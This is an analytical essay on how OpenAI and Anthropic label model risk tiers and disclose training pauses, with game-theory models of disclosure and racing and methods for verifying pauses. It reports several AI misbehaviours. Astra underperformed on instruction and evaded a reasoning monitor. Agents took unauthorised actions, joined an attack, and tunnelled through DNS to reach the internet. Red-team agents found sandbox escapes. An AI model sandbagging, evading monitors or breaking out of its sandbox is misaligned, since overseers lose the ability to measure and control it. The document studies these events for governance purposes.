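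The expert-led tests are the best support for the tier, because its definition concerns real, well-protected systems and attacks without human help. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants and had the targets' source code. It took 29 hours to break into a version of a widely used browser that lacked some of the public release's protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

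Irregular's results are less clear-cut. Astra's successful attacks included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw none succeed against "fully hardened targets", and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber tasks. OpenAI doesn't explain how those targets differed from the browser and operating system that its own experts used. The Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, but the expert-led section names only two kinds. An outsider can therefore accept every result in the card and still disagree about whether Astra is Critical. If OpenAI chose the wrong class, it chose one that requires more safeguards than the right one.

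The cyber section gives no threshold for Critical, but the biology section does, so readers can see how close Astra came. On a test of predicting how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble, Astra scored 0.528, and OpenAI's provisional threshold for Critical is 0.600. On a test of which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of different mammals, the best result was 0.45, and the threshold is 0.75. No result on the four current tests reached its threshold, and OpenAI rated Astra High in biology. The thresholds are not firm, since OpenAI chose them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, but publishing them lets critics dispute specific numbers.

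A model could also get a rating below a threshold by hiding what it can do. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately failed. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. These tests show that Astra can hide its ability when told to, not that it does so unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that was hiding its ability. This matters more for Astra's rating in AI research, which OpenAI placed below High, than for a Critical rating based on attacks Astra carried out.

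The Critical label also describes the model rather than the product most customers get. The results in the 1 September post came from a configuration for vetted security work. Astra in its standard form refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for Sol.

### "Sol capability or higher" and "Mythos-class"

OpenAI's monitoring rule for "models of Sol capability or higher" depends on a comparison with one product, Sol. That comparison can be unclear because a model that is stronger overall can still do worse on some tests. Astra is stronger than Sol overall, but in OpenAI's card it beat a standard method on a DNA design task 11.27% of the time, compared with 13.7% for Sol. It also scored 61.6% on a biology test by the nonprofit SecureBio, compared with 67.6% for Sol. Astra would still clearly count as "Sol capability or higher", but for a smaller or more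 specialised model the answer could depend on which test OpenAI chose.

An outsider also can't tell from the label when monitoring had to begin. A model improves during RL, so a run could start below Sol's level and finish above it. To identify that point, an outsider would need to know what OpenAI measures and how often. The name "Sol" also became ambiguous on 22 September, when OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's card about a new model called GPT-6 Sol.

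Such a label arguably makes sense inside the company, where staff who know Sol well can apply the rule to a new model without waiting for weeks of tests, and can treat doubtful cases as covered. The vagueness is worse for the public, who can't tell whether a model that OpenAI left unmonitored should have been monitored.

"Mythos-class" has no agreed boundary either. In April, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. In June, it reported that Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at tasks such as developing exploits, so the two make a natural group. Fable 5, which shares Mythos 5's weights, is harder to classify. When its safeguards detect cyber work, they pass the request to the weaker Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on those tasks. Counting Fable 5 as Mythos-class makes sense for someone worried about theft of the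 weights, but would mislead a customer who wants to know what the product will do in a security test.

### What outsiders know about Model 2

"Model 2" is even less descriptive, but Anthropic's August risk report gives a good deal more information about the model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes its description of the model as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", with a smaller jump than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's researchers use the model to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work.

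How much more capable Model 2 is depends on the measure. On Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index, it was 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Model 2 would therefore look like a much larger step to a reader worried about AI speeding up AI research than to one interested in general ability. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic didn't give Model 2 the usual range of general skills because it was meant for internal work. If he is right, the general index understates Model 2's capability for the purpose that matters most to the company.

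Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Axios presents the remark as about Model 2, while SiliconANGLE connects it to Anthropic's judgement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress. The two readings are compatible, since Model 2 was Anthropic's strongest model at the time, but they give different impressions of what remained uncertain.

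The name also doesn't tell an outsider why Anthropic is keeping Model 2 inside the company. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release them. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary on an incident-tracking site, instead states that Anthropic will not release the model because of concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz considers both explanations plausible and adds that releasing the model might help competitors. Only the first explanation comes directly from Anthropic, but it explains the company's general practice more than this particular decision, and an exploratory model could also be too dangerous to sell.

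If a company keeps using the same anonymous name for a model, readers can connect separate accounts of it without knowing the product name. For example, METR's November assessment of Anthropic also covered Model 2.

### Whether tiers compare across companies

OpenAI's and Anthropic's tiers match best in biology, because both companies separate help with known weapons from help with novel ones. Astra and Mythos 5 fall in the same place on the two scales, since each company applies the lower tier to its model as a precaution and judges the model to be below the upper one.

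It is harder to compare how close the models are to the upper tier. OpenAI gives scores and provisional marks. Anthropic warns that its judgement was much less clear than before and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This difference could mean that Mythos 5 is nearer than Astra to helping with novel weapons, or that Anthropic is more candid about its doubts. Both system cards include a test of the gene-therapy virus, so the results might be directly comparable if the companies used the same data and settings.

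The tiers can't be compared on cybersecurity. Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyber risks out of the core threat models in its risk report. Anthropic publishes cyber results in its system cards, but separately from its judgements about tiers. Astra is labelled "Critical" and Mythos 5 has no cyber tier. That difference may come from the frameworks, but a reader might conclude that only Astra is dangerous.

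Shared tests are a better basis for comparison than tiers. Both companies use ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and Anthropic reports results on both for Mythos 5.1. These results still need careful reading, because OpenAI changed its ExploitBench scoring slightly between Sol's card and Astra's, which raised the scores. Also, a test on which Astra gets 100% can no longer show whether a later model is better.

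A company can also change what a tier means. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report narrowed the threshold for novel biological weapons to whether a model can "substitute for the scarce human expertise". He thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other routes to such a weapon. A model below the threshold in August may therefore have been judged by a different standard from one below it in June.

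### "Low" and "very low"

Anthropic also rates risks in words, and the executive summaries in two versions of its June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 give different ratings for alignment risk. In the earlier version, whose changelog ends on 11 June, Anthropic wrote that its assessment "remains that risk is low". The later version reads "very low". Anthropic explains in a changelog entry dated 25 June that it corrected the summary to match the full assessment in another section of the card.

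The rating was "low" at first, and the stated reason for changing it was a mistake in the summary, not a new view of the model. Other documents support this explanation. Anthropic's earlier report on Mythos Preview had called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the word "remains" would not have fit a rating of "low". In July, Anthropic again said it had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk.

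The mistake stood for 16 days. Anyone who saved the June card before it was corrected would see "low" in both June and August, and might not realize that the August label was an increase.

The ratings are also coarse. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview posed a higher risk than earlier models, but rated both "very low". By August, "low" covered several different situations. The misalignment rating rose because of what Anthropic calls "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cyber tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company also downgraded a safety verdict from February after finding the gap in its filters. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* shows that this verdict was the rating for known chemical and biological weapons, and adds that automated research stayed at "low" but with less confidence. A reader who sees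 only "low" can't tell whether it reflects a known lapse in safeguards or a lack of good tests.

### Why vague labels arise

Vagueness can be a stable outcome even when nobody lies and everybody understands the company's motives. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed this in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), an economic theory paper about an informed sender whose claims carry no direct penalty and can't be checked.

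Suppose a model's capability, t, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The company knows t, but the audience has to estimate it. The audience loses (a − t)², where a is its estimate, so it wants to be accurate. The company loses (a − t − 0.1)², so it wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. Exact reports would not be credible, because if the audience believed them, a company whose model was at 0.5 would report 0.6.

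Broad labels can survive. Let the company call everything below some cut, c, "standard" and everything above it "advanced". The audience's best estimate is the middle of each range, which is c/2 for "standard" and (1 + c)/2 for "advanced". A company exactly at the cut must be indifferent between the labels, or companies close to it would switch. Its preferred estimate, c + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two:

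c + 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 0.25

This gives c = 0.3, and the audience estimates 0.15 when it sees "standard" and 0.65 when it sees "advanced". A company at 0.3 wants the audience to believe 0.4. Both estimates miss that by 0.25, so the company's squared loss is 0.0625 with either label. Companies below the cut prefer "standard", and companies above it prefer "advanced".

A third label would not be credible. In this model, each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 0.4. Three ranges would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long.

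The "advanced" label covers 70% of the scale, so it is not very informative, while "standard" narrows capability to the bottom 30%. If the company instead wants to seem 0.1 weaker than it is, the cut moves to 0.7 and the estimates become 0.35 for "standard" and 0.85 for "advanced", which makes "advanced" the more informative label. In both cases, readers learn more from the label that the company would rather not use.

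The company loses from this too. Its average loss is about 0.041 with two labels, but would be 0.01 if the audience always knew the exact capability. It would do better on average if it could commit to exact reporting. This gives a company a reason to welcome outside testers, even if it would sometimes like to exaggerate.

AI companies speak to more than one audience. Customers might reward a company for seeming strong, while regulators might restrict it for the same reason. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that, on the day OpenAI announced it couldn't rule out Critical capability, a White House official confirmed that the company had told the administration it planned to delay the release. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons found that a second audience can make a public message more or less credible.

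The earlier numbers illustrate both effects. If a company wants customers' estimate to be 0.1 too high and regulators' estimate to be 0.1 too low, and cares equally about both, the biases cancel. A false public statement would lose the company as much with one group as it gained with the other, so exact reports become credible. If the company instead wants customers' estimate to be 0.6 too high and has no reason to mislead regulators, it could give regulators exact reports in private. In public, its average bias would be 0.3, and no label is credible once the bias reaches 0.25.

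Other models deal with claims that a company can prove. In Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a seller can withhold evidence but can't fake it. Suppose each company has a safety score between 0 and 1 and wants to look safe. If all stayed silent, the audience would assume an average of 0.5, so companies above 0.5 would publish. The audience would then assume that the silent companies averaged 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too. This continues until every company except the worst has a reason to publish.

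That reasoning fails if the company might not have a score at all, as Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If the audience thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has no result, companies can withhold any score below about 0.41 and pass for companies that never ran the test. If the chance is only 10%, the threshold falls to about 0.24. Tests that have hit their ceiling, like Anthropic's, make it more believable that a company has no useful result, while a rule requiring companies to run a particular test makes it less believable.

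These models are not evidence of why any firm chose its words. OpenAI had an ordinary reason to be vague on 7 August, since it had reached its conclusion only the night before. It withheld the names of the products Astra attacked because their makers might not yet have fixed them. The models of unchecked talk also fit class labels better than tiers, because calling a model Critical obliges OpenAI to add safeguards and delay some work, while the label "Mythos-class" need not carry any such obligation.

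### Turning a class label into a measurement

OpenAI's cyber results show what a more informative version of "models of Sol capability or higher" could look like:

> We monitor all RL and tool-using evaluations for any model that solves at least 25 of the 226 FrontierCyber tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15% (95% confidence interval 11% to 20%), in tests by Irregular published on 3 September 2026.

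The threshold of 25 tasks is the lower end of a confidence interval that treats the tasks as a random sample of similar ones, so a model slightly weaker than Sol would still be covered. OpenAI may use a quite different measure, but an outsider could check a model against this illustrative one, and could object that the threshold is too high or the test unsuitable.

One such objection is that a rule about monitoring should also depend on whether a model can evade monitors. OpenAI's card includes a test by the UK's AISI of how well models solve maths problems without writing out their reasoning. AISI put Astra's "time horizon", the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time, at 30.9 minutes and Sol's at 3.6. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems before, and said it hadn't tested whether the model evades monitors. A second threshold on this measure would catch models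 that are poor at hacking but good at reasoning without writing it out.

There is little evidence on how labels affect trust. Mowshowitz writes that he takes companies' risk documents seriously but no longer literally. He would expect a company to change or work around a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed even if it was technically below the line. He therefore takes a tier as a hint about what the company will do rather than a promise, but he is only one reader, and an unusually attentive one.

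Companies might worry that admitting uncertainty would make them look less competent. Research on other subjects suggests that they would lose little trust if they used numbers. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran experiments with statistics on topics such as unemployment and migration. Giving a numerical range lowered trust only slightly, and less than a vague verbal warning of uncertainty did. People may react differently to a range around a model's hacking score, but the finding gives companies little reason to prefer "cannot rule out" to a number once they have one.

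## Whether outsiders can tell what was paused

Once OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, it had to hold back some of its work on the model. The table lists the main pauses and restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, including which work stopped and for how long, where known. "Not given" means the developer left the detail out of its announcement, and "not reported" means it is missing from the press accounts cited below.

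| Pause or restriction | What stopped | What continued | Start | End | Announced | Stated reason | Condition for resuming | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use | Staff use of one model | Not reported | Not reported | Limited use resumed several weeks before the announcement | 20 July | Model got around safeguards (implied) | Not reported | None reported |
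| OpenAI: research inference | Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Not given | "Immediately" after the Hugging Face incident; date not given | Job by job; dates not given | 18 August | Hugging Face incident | New security controls | None reported |
| OpenAI: two-week RL pause | RL on latest models meant for deployment | Not given | Not given | Not given | 18 August | Harden research systems, extend monitoring | Not given | None reported |
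| OpenAI: Astra work | Astra work below a stricter security standard | Astra work that met the standard | 7 August | Not given | 7 August | Possible Critical cyber capability | Move to systems that meet the standard | White House official, but only that OpenAI planned to delay release |
| OpenAI: held run | Largest planned frontier RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Not given | 28 August | 18 August; end announced 1 September | Test safeguards, gather evidence of alignment | Same, with no threshold given | None reported |
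| Anthropic: evaluations and RL | Cyber evaluations of pre-release models; higher-risk RL environments | Other RL (implied) | 23 July | Most RL resumed by 31 August | 31 August | Unauthorised actions by agents | Manual review or better monitoring | None reported |
| OpenAI: September pause | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | ChatGPT and the public API | 20 September | 1 October | 25 September; end announced 23 October | Agent reached the internet | Gap closed, more security testing | None reported |
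| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Press report, 28 September | Model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | Not reported | None reported |
| Anthropic: pretraining delay | Start of pretraining for its next model | Smaller-scale research | November; day not given | January 2027 at the earliest | 26 October and 30 November | Prevent theft; improve alignment | Company satisfied with its progress | None reported |
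| Anthropic: release hold | General release of new frontier models | Sale of existing models | Not reported | Open | 30 November | Needs to get better at spotting misuse | Same, with no threshold reported | Customers can see what is on sale |
| Anthropic: 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model in capability research | Safety and security research | End of the model's training | 14 days later | 30 November | Time to study the model first | 14 days pass | None reported |

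In June, the US government also suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic didn't choose that halt, and the government could confirm it. For nearly everything in the table, outsiders have only the developer's word.

### Pauses that ended before the public heard of them

OpenAI disclosed in July that it had paused internal use of a model. IT Brief New Zealand reported that limited use had already resumed several weeks earlier, under new controls. In one of OpenAI's examples of the model's behaviour, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

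Anthropic took 39 days to disclose its own halts. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company stopped outside cyber evaluations of pre-release models, briefly stopped its own tests, and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks and supporting software in which a model trains. Some of the higher-risk environments were still paused on 31 August. The amount of training affected depends on how many environments counted as higher-risk, which Axios does not report.

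Silence about a pause can mislead people. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. By then, Anthropic had halted evaluations and paused some RL environments, but it didn't disclose this until 12 days later. Readers could easily have concluded that Anthropic hadn't needed to pause anything, though the claim may have been defensible because Anthropic had paused only its riskier environments.

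Late disclosure also weakens public pressure, because people can't press a company to maintain a pause they haven't heard of. *Coordinated Pausing*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers pause certain work whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The fully voluntary version of this proposal relies on public pressure to make developers comply.

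### What stopped at OpenAI in August

OpenAI had at least three overlapping halts in August, and its two main posts describe them differently.

OpenAI's post of 18 August describes the two-week RL pause in the past tense, so the pause probably began by 4 August. It could have begun as early as July, after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI did not tell Reuters when the pause began. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training "for two weeks after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", which could mean the two weeks directly after the break-in or a later two-week period. At the end of August, Axios wrote that OpenAI "had committed to" a two-week pause, as if it were still to come.

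The stated scope of the pause also changed. In August, it covered RL on "our latest models intended for deployment", which sounds like all RL on those models. In September, OpenAI said it covered "certain frontier training (including certain training for Astra)", so other training on Astra could have continued throughout.

OpenAI's descriptions of the run it put on hold don't quite match. In August, OpenAI called it the "largest planned" run and said it remained on hold, which suggests that it hadn't started. In September, OpenAI wrote that it had "restarted" a run that was "previously paused". An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI interrupted a run in progress or postponed one that hadn't started.

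The restrictions on Astra have no clear end. On 18 August, "a significant number of workloads" were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. It didn't give the number of workloads or their share of Astra's computing power. Two weeks later it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, but it didn't say whether they involved Astra.

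### When OpenAI's September pause began and ended

The September pause followed an incident in a training run. OpenAI had given an agent a search task and a stored copy of the web, but no access to the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent reached the internet through the domain name system (DNS), which translates web addresses into numerical ones. The agent hid questions to a public chatbot inside DNS requests. After the chatbot correctly named the capital of France, the agent sent it 18 more questions.

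An alarm went off within 15 minutes, according to the Chinese news site Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

Press reports disagree about the date of the incident. NDTV's syndicated report, *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, puts it on 2 September. OpenAI's statement of 23 October, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), puts it on 20 September, as did the company's September report. OpenAI also counted 11 days from the start of the pause to 1 October, which fits only the later date, so the syndicated report probably left the zero off "20".

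The wider pause is harder to date. In October, OpenAI wrote that it had paused frontier training on 20 September, but in its September report it wrote that it had stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest. It announced that decision on 25 September, so the wider pause lasted between 6 and 11 days, depending on when OpenAI made the decision.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Someone who read the first announcement on 25 September and waited for news would have thought for 28 days that training was paused, and been wrong for the last 22. A one-line notice on 1 October would have prevented this without disclosing any security details.

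The scope of the pause is also ambiguous. OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, all training of those models stopped, including pretraining. If it applies to the whole list, pretraining could have continued, because a model learning to predict text doesn't need tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed RL and internal inference on 1 October. The article doesn't mention pretraining, which is consistent with pretraining having continued but doesn't prove it.

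OpenAI had said in September that it would not continue training the model involved in the incident, so "resumed" doesn't mean that it went back to the same run.

OpenAI had set two conditions for resuming. It had to confirm that it had closed the DNS gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The second condition had no pass mark, so OpenAI could meet it whatever the testers found. The testers were teams of AI agents, and OpenAI reported that they found weaknesses that let agents escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. It also reported that they found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and decided for itself that this was enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) mentions no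 outside check of that decision.

OpenAI kept one restriction after the pause and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that this will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but OpenAI didn't say what those safeguards would be. Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' internet access about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*.

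### Anthropic's delay in the prospectus and in the essay

Anthropic's October prospectus and Amodei's November essay describe the delay to pretraining in terms that are compatible but far from identical.

The stated lengths, "at least six weeks" and "more than a month", are consistent, and the reasons overlap. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the prospectus attributes the delay to stronger safeguards against theft of model weights and intellectual property. Amodei's essay adds a second purpose, improving the model's alignment. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes him as writing that the delay was "primarily in order to give us time" for both.

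The added reason makes the delay look more like restraint, since even a company that cared only about profit would guard its weights against theft. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't pace the frontier on its own. That reading fits a delay for security better than the delay in Amodei's essay, which he offers as an example of pacing.

The two documents could also leave different impressions of what caused the delay. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. The prospectus also discloses that Anthropic's models had got into outside computer systems during tests, and NDTV mentioned both the delay and those incidents in its opening sentence, so a reader could easily assume that the incidents led to the delay.

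Anthropic filed the prospectus on 26 October, and Amodei wrote that pretraining had moved from November to January. If the prospectus and Amodei describe the same decision, investors first read about the delay before pretraining was due to start, and no training had stopped. A delay of exactly six weeks that ends in January must start on or after 20 November. If Anthropic had planned to begin on 1 November, the delay would be at least two months. Amodei didn't give exact dates, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay is.

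The prospectus and Amodei may be describing different delays. Press accounts of the prospectus refer to a "new" frontier base model, and Amodei refers to "our next model", but neither names the model. Anthropic could have postponed pretraining once before the filing and again in November. A single decision is the simpler explanation, because the length, the stage of training and the main reason all match. A code name like "Model 5" in both documents would have shown whether the delay was the same.

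Most of the delay was also still to come when Amodei announced it, so the announcement was partly a promise, and nobody can confirm before January that Anthropic kept it. Amodei wrote that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by then.

The definition of the release hold is similarly unclear. Anthropic released two models on 9 November and announced on 30 November that it was holding back new frontier models. Either the hold began after those releases, or the two models didn't count as frontier models. Lotz reports that the 14-day wait applies to a model that "advances the frontier". Anthropic decides which models do that and when a model's training has ended.

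### How headlines widened the pauses

Press coverage tended to make the pauses sound broader than they were. Fortune's headline for the two-week halt to RL on some models was *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and The Stack's was *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. The Stack's article quoted OpenAI's statement that smaller-scale training was continuing, so anyone who read the article could tell that the pause was partial.

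In August, Axios reported that OpenAI would slow work on Astra and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), an AI-generated summary, described this as a pause in the model's development. But OpenAI wrote on 18 August that some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements and that only the rest were on hold.

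NDTV's headline about the prospectus was that Anthropic "halts AI training", and its first sentence described a pause of more than a month in training the company's next flagship model. Only in the second paragraph did NDTV report that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, so there was no pretraining under way to halt. Freedom Bunker later wrote that Anthropic "halts next model".

The companies contribute to inaccurate headlines about pauses. OpenAI said in October that it had "paused frontier training", which was broader than the list of what it had resumed. Editors have little space in a headline, and "paused training" is shorter than "paused reinforcement learning on certain models". A company that wants an accurate headline could state the scope of the pause in the first sentence of its announcement.

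### What could confirm a pause

To confirm a pause, someone has to establish that the company wasn't training the model on any of the computers it could use. Finding one computer idle isn't enough, because the company could be training the model on another. Four kinds of evidence would help, and each has a different gap.

The simplest method is a signed statement from an evaluator inside the company. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave outside investigators extensive data on its agents' actions. METR (2026) used this data to establish that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them had joined the attack. An evaluator with similar access to the company's job records could confirm that no RL job for a given model ran between two dates. For Anthropic's 14-day wait, the evaluator would need the date of the last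 training step and a log of who used the model. The evaluator would miss any cluster the company didn't show them and any job that staff had labelled as something else. They would also need permission to publish the result.

Records of computing use would provide stronger evidence, especially if they came from the firms that rent out the chips as well as from the developer. The records would need to show which job used which chips, because a company that stops one run will normally give the chips to other work, and its total use may not fall. Even then, RL is hard to recognise from chip activity alone, because much of it consists of running the model on tasks, which a company also does when it serves customers or tests a model.

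Checkers could get around this by examining the model instead of the chips. A developer saves copies of a model's weights during training. It could give the checker a cryptographic fingerprint of the latest copy, a short code that changes if any of the weights change but reveals nothing about them. If the developer later claims that it resumed from that copy, the checker can compare the fingerprints. The checker can also rerun a short stretch of the training to see whether it turns one saved copy into the next, allowing for small numerical differences between machines. But a dishonest developer could pause the declared copy and train a duplicate in secret. To rule that out, the checker would have to account for all the developer's chips.

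Outsiders such as grid operators can measure a data centre's electricity use without the developer's cooperation. This is most useful for detecting a pause when a whole data centre shuts down, which none of the pauses in the table required. Suppose a site draws 300 megawatts and a paused run used a tenth of the site's chips, which draw a quarter of their usual power when idle. If the chips account for all of the site's power, its draw falls by 22.5 megawatts, or 7.5%. A change in customer demand could easily have the same effect. If the company gives the chips to another job, the draw may not fall at all. Outsiders might learn from power data that a new site built for one large pretraining run was still idle in December, but only if they knew which run the site was for.

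A delay is harder to confirm than a halt, because a checker has to know when the company originally planned to train. Anthropic's records could show that it wasn't pretraining a model in December, but not that it had ever planned to. A company could address this by filing a dated plan with a regulator or an evaluator before each major training run. If the plan is commercially sensitive, the company could publish only a cryptographic hash of it and reveal the document later. But a company could file a start date it knows it can't meet and later present the delay as caution. It could also file several plans and reveal the one that suits it, so whoever holds the plans would have to accept only one per model and keep a record of every revision. A checker would also need records of the company's training jobs, because a filed plan can't show whether training was actually delayed.

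Job records and an evaluator would probably have been enough to confirm what OpenAI paused in September, since the pause was short and the company had defined the models involved, at least internally. Checking Anthropic's pretraining delay would require the original schedule, which outsiders don't have. The company could still show evaluators internal documents from before 26 October that give the planned date. These would be weaker evidence than a plan given to an outsider at the time, but stronger than an essay published afterwards.

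Even a confirmed pause might not slow AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. If a company stops an RL run for two weeks and then adds enough chips to finish on the original date, the pause doesn't count as pacing under that definition because it didn't delay the model. To tell the difference, a checker would need to know when the company expected the model to reach a given capability and when the model actually reached it.

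## Whether disclosure helps rival labs slow down together

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that this was because no lab could trust its competitors to join in. If he is right, a lab that announces a credible pause might make it safe for its rivals to pause too.

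### Pausing as an assurance game

Suppose two labs each choose whether to pause or race without seeing the other's choice. The table gives one lab's payoffs, and the other lab's are the same.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab pauses** | 4 | 0 |
| **Lab races** | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both labs prefer a joint pause, but a lab that pauses alone falls behind, so each may race only because it fears that the other will. Suppose a joint pause is worth 4 to each lab, pausing alone 0, racing alone 3, and racing together 2. If a lab thinks its rival will pause with probability p, the expected value of pausing is 4p and that of racing is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. The lab should therefore pause only if p is above 2/3. Two labs that each put the chance at 1/2 will both race, even though both would prefer a joint pause.

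An announcement can raise p. Suppose a lab starts at 1/2, every pausing lab makes the announcement, and a share q of non-pausing labs could make it too. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a lab making the announcement is really pausing is:

p = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q) = 1 / (1 + q)

This is above 2/3 only if q is below 1/2, that is, if fewer than half of the non-pausing labs can make the same announcement.

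Vague announcements are likely to fail this test. Almost any large developer could truthfully say that it had "paused some frontier training", because it runs many jobs and has usually stopped one of them. If 80% of non-pausing labs could make the same claim, p rises only to 56%, and the rival keeps racing. If the announcement names the model, the stage of training and the dates, and an evaluator confirms it, perhaps only 10% of non-pausing labs could match it, which would raise p to 91%.

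A lab that intends to race has a reason to falsely announce a pause, since its payoff is 3 if its rival pauses and 2 if its rival races. How much the lab would lose by making a false statement therefore matters a great deal.

The threshold also depends on how bad it is to pause alone. If pausing alone is worth *a* instead of 0, a lab should pause when *p* is above (2 − *a*)/(3 − *a*). A lab that gains recruits and customers by pausing might get 1, which lowers the threshold to 1/2. A long lead has a similar effect, because the lab can lose some of it and still be ahead. Outside checks also raise *a*, since a lab that learns early that its rival is cheating can start training again and get 2. If checkers catch half of all cheats in time, *a* rises from 0 to 1.

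Having more rivals makes a joint pause harder. If a lab has four competitors that decide independently, and one of them racing is as bad as all of them racing, the lab needs to be about 90% confident that each one will pause.

The hopeful argument depends most on the assumption that a lab prefers a joint pause to racing alone. If racing while the other pauses were worth 5 instead of 3, a lab would do better by racing whatever it expected its rival to do. A rival that fully believed a lab's announcement of a pause would then learn only that it could win by racing. Disclosure can help labs trust each other, but a lab that prefers winning to a joint pause needs a different incentive, such as a legal penalty.

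### How information can make a race more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that labs may take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. In their model, from *Racing to the Precipice*, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

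The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is "enmity". If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

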